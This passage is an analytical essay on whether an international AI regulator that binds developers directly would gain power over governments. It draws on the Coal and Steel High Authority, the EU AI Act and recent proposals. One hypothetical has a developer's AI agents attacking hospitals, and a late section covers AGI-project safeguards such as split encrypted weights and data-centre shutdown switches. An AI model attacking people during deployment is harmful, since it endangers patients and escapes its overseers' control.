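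The letter that Uuk describes asks the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, through which national financial authorities agree on recommendations that do not legally bind banks or governments. A similar body for AI might help regulators share information about incidents, but it would have no direct powers unless its members granted them.

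The EU wants a global agreement. Virkkunen says Brussels is pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. The Commission hopes the Democrats' victory in the American congressional elections of November 2026 will make agreement more likely. An agreement negotiated in these forums would normally bind governments, which could then choose whether to create a regulator with its own powers.

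### International proposals that address developers

*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, suggested a more direct arrangement. AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power would be subject to an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers released their models. The paper did not explain whom the authority's orders would legally bind. The arrangement appears to give the authority direct power over projects, but the paper compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which deals with companies through states.

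A treaty would have to settle this in its wording. Take two invented clauses about licences:

- "Each party shall ensure that no developer in its territory trains an advanced model without a licence."
- "No developer shall train an advanced model without a licence from the Agency."

Under the first clause, each government passes its own law and issues the licences, and a developer that ignores the rule breaks only national law. Under the second, the Agency decides who may train a model, and a developer that trains one without permission breaks the treaty's own rule. The second clause would still need provisions like those of the coal and steel treaty on when an order takes effect, where a developer can appeal, and who collects a fine.

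Licensing by the Agency would also go further than either European example, since neither the High Authority nor the Commission received the power to license investment or training.

### Voluntary access

Developers can also let outsiders examine their models without being legally required to, and the Commission depended on such offers before its powers took effect. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May 2026 OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, but a spokesman said the talks were not far enough along for him to speculate about access. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly.

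In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators might learn more than a regulator that sends written questions, because they could watch a model's development day to day and talk to staff. They might also notice an incident that the developer missed.

But an invited evaluator depends on the developer's continued agreement. The developer can decide which models to show, and it can end the arrangement if the findings embarrass it or a competitor seems to be gaining ground. An ordinary contract could make withdrawal harder by requiring notice or compensation, but the developer would still have chosen its terms. By contrast, a provider that refuses the Commission access under Article 92 risks a fine even if it never agreed to the evaluation.

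If a provider of a model with systemic risk enters a structured dialogue with the AI Office and offers commitments to reduce that risk, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission make them binding by decision. A promise to admit outside evaluators could perhaps qualify, if the Commission accepted it as a way of reducing the risk. In return, the Commission would declare that it had no further grounds for action. If the provider later broke its commitments, the Commission could reopen any fine proceedings it had closed.

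## Whether direct power over developers would widen an international body's reach

When the Commission makes a developer's promise binding, it restricts one company. Some people hope, and others fear, that such powers would also give an international body some control over governments. That depends on the body's reach, meaning whom it can bind, in what matters, and how far it can enforce its orders without a government's help.

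### The argument in four steps

1. A body that can bind developers does not need governments to agree to each order.
2. By questioning developers and testing their models, it learns things that governments do not know.
3. It can punish a developer without a national court judging whether the developer deserves it.
4. It therefore gains power over national policy through the firms.

Suppose a government plans to run its tax offices with one company's model, and an international body orders the company to withdraw the model because it helps users make weapons. The government must now change its plan, even though the body gave it no order. Power over a company gives the body power over government policy in this way only if the government can neither find another supplier nor shield the company from the order.

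Ernst Haas hoped that the Community's authority over coal and steel would spread to other industries. According to Alter and Steinberg, he expected those industries to notice the benefits of common rules and demand them too.

Among writers on AI, Bayer, in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, comes closest to wanting such a body. Her organisation would register or license the application programming interfaces (APIs) through which customers' software usually reaches high-risk models on developers' computers. It could cut off anyone who broke its rules. She argues that this would work without coercion by states or the ratification of a treaty. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) suggests independent oversight bodies that could compel evidence, but warns that too much centralisation creates "brittle single points of failure".

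The strongest fears concern bodies that would build AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the first project to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do. The project's board would probably decide what principles the system followed. If the system then improved very quickly, the project might become a world government in practice, even if its founders had not intended it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a joint project led by the United States and concedes that it would concentrate power, reducing the number of leading projects "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

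These fears apply only partly to a regulator that just inspects and fines, because it does not direct what a model does. Politicians may not draw that distinction. In September 2026 Donald Trump told the United Nations that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

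### The coal and steel record

The High Authority could demand data, act against cartels and fine firms without asking ministers, but it needed their consent to impose production quotas. Ministers refused quotas for coal in 1959 and approved them for steel in 1980. Quotas also affected national policy more directly than most orders did. A limit on how much a Ruhr company could sell would have affected how many miners kept their jobs, which the West German government considered a matter for itself to decide.

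But ministers had not kept a veto everywhere, and the German government could not save the Ruhr mines' joint selling system. A body can therefore act against a government's wishes in areas where the government gave up its veto in advance. Governments negotiating an AI treaty would know this and probably choose those areas carefully.

The High Authority also learned things that ministries did not know, such as the discounts hidden in a steelworks' invoices. But most of its figures came from the firms and their associations, and it had to publish data that governments might find useful. Much of what it learned therefore informed governments too. Its knowledge also did not always help it to act, as the Monnet margin showed.

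No national judge could review whether a fine was fair, but a minister had to confirm the decision and national officers had to collect the money. A government could do both and still protect the firm. If the High Authority fined a steelworks 10 million, for example, the finance ministry could offset the fine by giving the company a low-interest loan that saved it 10 million in interest. Governments were already supporting their steelmakers in such ways for other reasons.

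At first, authority did not spread as Haas had hoped. France rejected a European defence community in 1954, and governments turned down a proposed transport community. The European Economic Community, which began work in 1958, had weaker means of making its members comply than the Coal and Steel Community had. According to Alter and Steinberg, its Commission could take a government to court, but if it won, the court only declared that the government had failed in its duty.

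European institutions later became much more powerful, and the AI Act is one result. Governments granted those powers through new treaties and laws, not as a result of orders to steelworks. The coal and steel treaty mattered more as a model. Negotiators used it as a standard text, and its procedure for national courts to ask the European Court what European law means passed into the wider legal system, where it became very important.

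Alter and Steinberg also suggest that the High Authority's readiness to step back may have reassured governments and made further integration easier to accept. If so, European institutions gained more reach in the long run because the High Authority used its powers cautiously. This is hard to prove, but it is nearly the opposite of what the four-step argument implies.

### How AI developers differ from steelworks

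The High Authority supervised hundreds of firms, whereas *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts only five companies that control the main foundation models, the general models that others build products on. That count may be too low, since the Commission sent its safety questions to about ten. At the pace of the Brescia inspection, one team could still visit ten developers twice a year. A regulator could also hold a hearing for each of the ten, while the High Authority could hardly have punished nearly every steelmaker at once in 1953. The small number of developers therefore widens a regulator's reach, provided that the regulator has power over them.

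An international body's reach over AI developers would depend on which countries joined. The United States and China dominate AI development, so if either stayed out of an AI treaty, the body would lose a large part of the industry it was meant to regulate. The High Authority did not have this problem with coal, because France and West Germany, which mined most of the Community's coal, were both members. At the UN in September 2026, China's ambassador called for stronger regulatory frameworks, while the United States opposed a global regulator, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

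Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* draws on an international organisation for communication satellites and concludes that any feasible arrangement must be desirable to the United States. Securing American membership could require large concessions. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the United States would have 52 percent of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so it could pass them alone, and it could block any proposal. Under the coal and steel treaty, France and the three smallest members could outvote West Germany. The Forethought plan is for a project that builds AI, but the United States might ask for similar terms in a regulator.

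Developers' ties to national security would mostly narrow an international body's reach. Steel had military uses too, which was Schuman's reason for the Community. But inspecting AI carries a risk that inspecting steel output did not, because an inspector with access to a model's weights could take the model itself. A government that used the model for cyber operations would hesitate to admit foreign inspectors. It might also move the work into a defence laboratory and claim that the treaty did not apply there. Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that the American executive increasingly controls the most advanced AI and makes decisions based on personal loyalties, with little regard for long-run consequences. If he is right, even a willing developer might be unable to cooperate with an international body.

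Security fears can also lead rival countries to cooperate, but usually through their governments. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States and China discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Such a system would help with incidents like the attack on Hugging Face without giving anyone power over a developer.

Unlike a coal mine, a developer can also move, by copying its models' weights to another country and hiring its staff there. If a treaty's rules cost a developer 50 million a year and moving cost 200 million, the developer would gain by moving as soon as it expected the rules to last more than four years, provided nothing else changed. The threat to leave might be enough to make its government ask for weaker rules. Data centres are harder to move because they need large buildings and a lot of electricity,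 so a body with power over data centres would lose less of its reach when developers moved than one with power only over companies.

A developer's ability to move matters less if the law applies based on where its customers are, as the AI Act does. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act can apply to a provider outside the EU if its system affects people inside. A developer that moves from Paris to California therefore keeps its duties under the Act as long as it has European customers. This gives the Act a wider reach than the High Authority had.

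A steelworks' output is also easier to measure than a model's abilities. Inspectors can weigh steel, but a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability may pass it when given better instructions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds significant gaps in countries' evaluation, verification and accountability. Computing power is the nearest equivalent to tonnage, because inspectors can trace it through chips and electricity bills. But it measures only what goes into a model. A developer that finds a more efficient training method may make its next model more dangerous without using more computing power.

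Poor measurement narrows a regulator's reach by making breaches harder to prove, but it could also give the regulator more discretion over the companies it does control. A steelworks accused of exceeding its quota could produce its casting records, whereas a developer accused of creating an unacceptable risk may have no comparable way to show that the risk is small. Judges who cannot measure the risk either might defer to the regulator, much as the Court of Justice usually deferred to the High Authority on economic questions.

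### Three developers and one agency

A hypothetical international agency could demand information from developers, test their models, fine them and stop sales. It could also stop a training run, a power the Commission does not clearly have. The table shows how far these powers would go against three developers.

| What the agency does | Developer in a willing member state | Developer whose member government backs its refusal | Developer in a non-member state that sells in member states |
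|---|---|---|---|
| Demands information or a test | National officials can help | The government may withhold it as a state secret | The developer may comply to keep its customers |
| Imposes a fine | The government collects it | The agency needs assets in another member state | The agency needs assets in a member state |
| Stops sales | Works | Works in the other member states | Works in the member states |
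| Stops a training run | Works | Fails unless the developer gives in | Fails unless the developer values its customers more |

The agency has the most power over a developer whose government is willing to enforce its orders, but it may add little there, since that government could have given the same orders itself. The government still benefits because competitors in other member states face the same rules, and because ministers can blame an unpopular order on the agency, as they blamed steel closures on Brussels. The agency could also bind a later government. If it has halted a training run and an election brings in ministers who want the run to resume, the order remains in force until the agency withdraws it or a court annuls it. The agency would then have gained power over national policy, although that power comes from an earlier government's consent to the treaty.

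If the developer's government supports its refusal, the agency depends on other member states to enforce its orders. Suppose the developer earns 70 percent of its income at home and 30 percent in other member states. The agency might stop those foreign sales and, if the treaty allowed it, seize money the developer held abroad. The developer would lose at most 30 percent of its income plus those assets, and its own government might compensate it. France hinted that it might disobey coal quotas, but the 1959 vote meant this was never tested, so the High Authority's record does not show how such a dispute would end.

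The Commission is already dealing with developers outside the EU's member states, though they seem the hardest to reach. According to Mätzler, the AI Office expects foreign providers to have appointed a representative in the EU. The office can send demands to that representative, who may own nothing worth seizing. The Commission's main leverage is its control over access to customers. On 11 September 2026 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

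American companies sometimes change their products in response to European law. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large online platforms. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that Google stopped favouring its other services in its search results that September. The timing suggests that the law had an effect, but changing a page of search results is much easier than giving up an AI model.

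The value of the market limits what the agency can demand. Suppose an American developer expects a profit of 1 billion a year in the member states. It will probably accept extra tests that cost 200 million, but if the agency orders it to abandon a new model worth 5 billion a year elsewhere, it will leave the market and train the model anyway. The members' own needs also limit the agency, because their hospitals and companies lose the product when the agency bans it. Members with no good substitute may ask the agency to give way before the developer does.

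Still, this third case is the best support for the four-step argument. If a developer finds it cheaper to sell one version everywhere, customers in its own country may get a model shaped by a law that their legislature never passed. Golpayegani and colleagues note that some writers call this spread of EU rules the Brussels effect. The developer's government can try to stop this spread by threatening the member states with tariffs or other retaliation. In the 1960s, when American steelmakers wanted protection from imports, the United States pressed Europe to limit its steel exports. Alter and Steinberg think the member states let the Community negotiate for all of them because they wanted to avoid American retaliation. Outside pressure might unite an agency's members in the same way, or might persuade the most exposed member to give in.

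### Capture and weakness

An agency might have wide powers and use them to benefit the firms it regulates. The large steelmakers' role in the scrap fund and in Eurofer showed how this could begin. An AI agency would be more exposed to capture because so few companies employ the people who understand the newest models. Its staff might avoid offending those companies if they hoped to work for them later.

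Competition also tempts developers to press for weaker rules or to offer self-regulation that may fail. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes conditions in which a careful developer falls behind its rivals. The experts estimated, from their own judgement, a 14 to 17 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes from competitive pressure and failed governance if current practices continue.

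Large developers might also want strict rules. Suppose a licence requires tests that cost 50 million per model. That is half of sales for a company with sales of 100 million, but 0.25 percent for one with sales of 20 billion. A rule written to prevent disasters could therefore protect the largest firms from new competitors. A developer can prefer safety rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford and still be sincere in its warnings about AI. The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”* reports one such warning, in which Sam Altman told the Security Council that no person, company or country should use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else.

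Bayer proposes several defences against capture. Her organisation would publish its decisions and audit results, rotate its seats and hear appeals. States could veto basic standards but not their technical enforcement. Companies would help to regulate access to models but could not define the risk categories on their own. The last rule would be hard to apply, because a company that helps decide how to test for a risk also influences what counts as one. The judges in Meroni dealt with a similar problem by forbidding the High Authority to hand its discretion to private bodies.

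Better sources of information could make the Commission less dependent on developers. According to etailment, it is building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, so that it doesn't have to rely only on what providers tell it. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on others' models. The regulator might learn more from an employee who knows about a concealed failure than from the company's official reply. The Commission may still not act on what it learns.

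The more immediate danger seems to be that an international body would be too weak. On 22 September 2026, twenty countries asked UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models passed certain levels of capability (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Convening governments does not stop a developer from training a model. Canada's artificial intelligence minister, Evan Solomon, wants the proposed Technology Stability Board to evaluate models before release (Narcity, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). But he would model it on the Financial Stability Board, which cannot give orders. *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (Global News, 2026) reports that on 3 December Solomon still would not confirm that the board would exist.

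Voluntary pledges have similar gaps. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and six governments have signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies promised to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed, and nobody has explained how the signatories would enforce the promises.

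Existing agreements suggest a trade-off between membership and power. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics has the support of 193 countries, but it is voluntary and addressed to governments, as Golpayegani and colleagues note. The AI Act binds companies, but the EU has only 27 members. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged the Security Council to create binding international rules instead of relying on companies to regulate themselves, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Such rules would need support from governments that currently reject them, so for now an international body is more likely to be too weak to restrain developers than strong enough to rule states through those developers.

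### Courts, narrow mandates and expiry dates

Supporters of a strong agency can answer fears of abuse by pointing to legal limits. The coal and steel treaty listed specific powers, set a fixed term, and provided for a court, which ruled against the High Authority over the scrap fund and the Monnet margin. Firms' own right to sue mattered because a government that benefited from an unlawful order would have had little reason to challenge it.

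A narrow mandate also makes it easier for rival countries to join. Bayer would confine her organisation to catastrophic risks and leave out privacy, bias and market regulation, on which governments disagree. But she expects it could later add branches for ethics, human rights or data governance. She presents this growth as voluntary, and member governments might welcome it, though a government that joined only to prevent catastrophes could come under pressure to accept the rest. Even without new branches, a regulator could justify very intrusive orders by arguing that almost any advanced model carried some risk of catastrophe.

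An expiry date forces governments to decide again whether they want an arrangement, but it may not end the powers that officials exercised under it. Under Forethought's draft treaty for an AGI project, the members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of creating AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The coal and steel treaty ended on schedule in 2002, as the Commission had announced in 1991, but the Community's competition policy and its role in trade negotiations passed to the wider European institutions.

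The main objection to all these limits is that they may fail in an emergency. Bayer's organisation would have a rapid-response unit that could meet within hours. Suppose the organisation learns that a developer's agents are attacking hospitals, and it orders the developer to shut down every data centre that runs them. A court might decide a year later that shutting down two would have been enough. By then the agents would have stopped and the developer's customers would have gone elsewhere. But if the organisation had acted more slowly and carefully, patients might have died. Judges would know this and might hesitate to suspend the next order.

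The coal and steel record supports both sides of this dispute. Article 58 reserved production quotas for a manifest crisis, but in the 1980s this emergency power became an ordinary way to manage the steel industry. However, the governments wanted the steel quotas and could have ended them, and in 1959 they had refused quotas for coal. In both cases, the governments decided whether the limits on this power held.

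An AI emergency could be different if the agency had capabilities that its members lacked. The Commission can already demand access to a model's weights for testing. An agency that kept copies from several developers would hold some of the most powerful systems in the world, and Forethought's fear about a project that builds AI would start to apply to a regulator. The agency could avoid this by testing models only on the developers' computers, but it would then depend on the developers' equipment and honesty.

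Forethought proposes stricter safeguards for its own project. The founding members would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and two thirds would have to agree before anyone could unlock the model. Their leaders would also have switches to shut down the data centres. Unlike a right of appeal, these controls would not depend on a judge acting in time. But Forethought recommends splitting the weights only if technically feasible, and two thirds of the founders could still agree to misuse the model.
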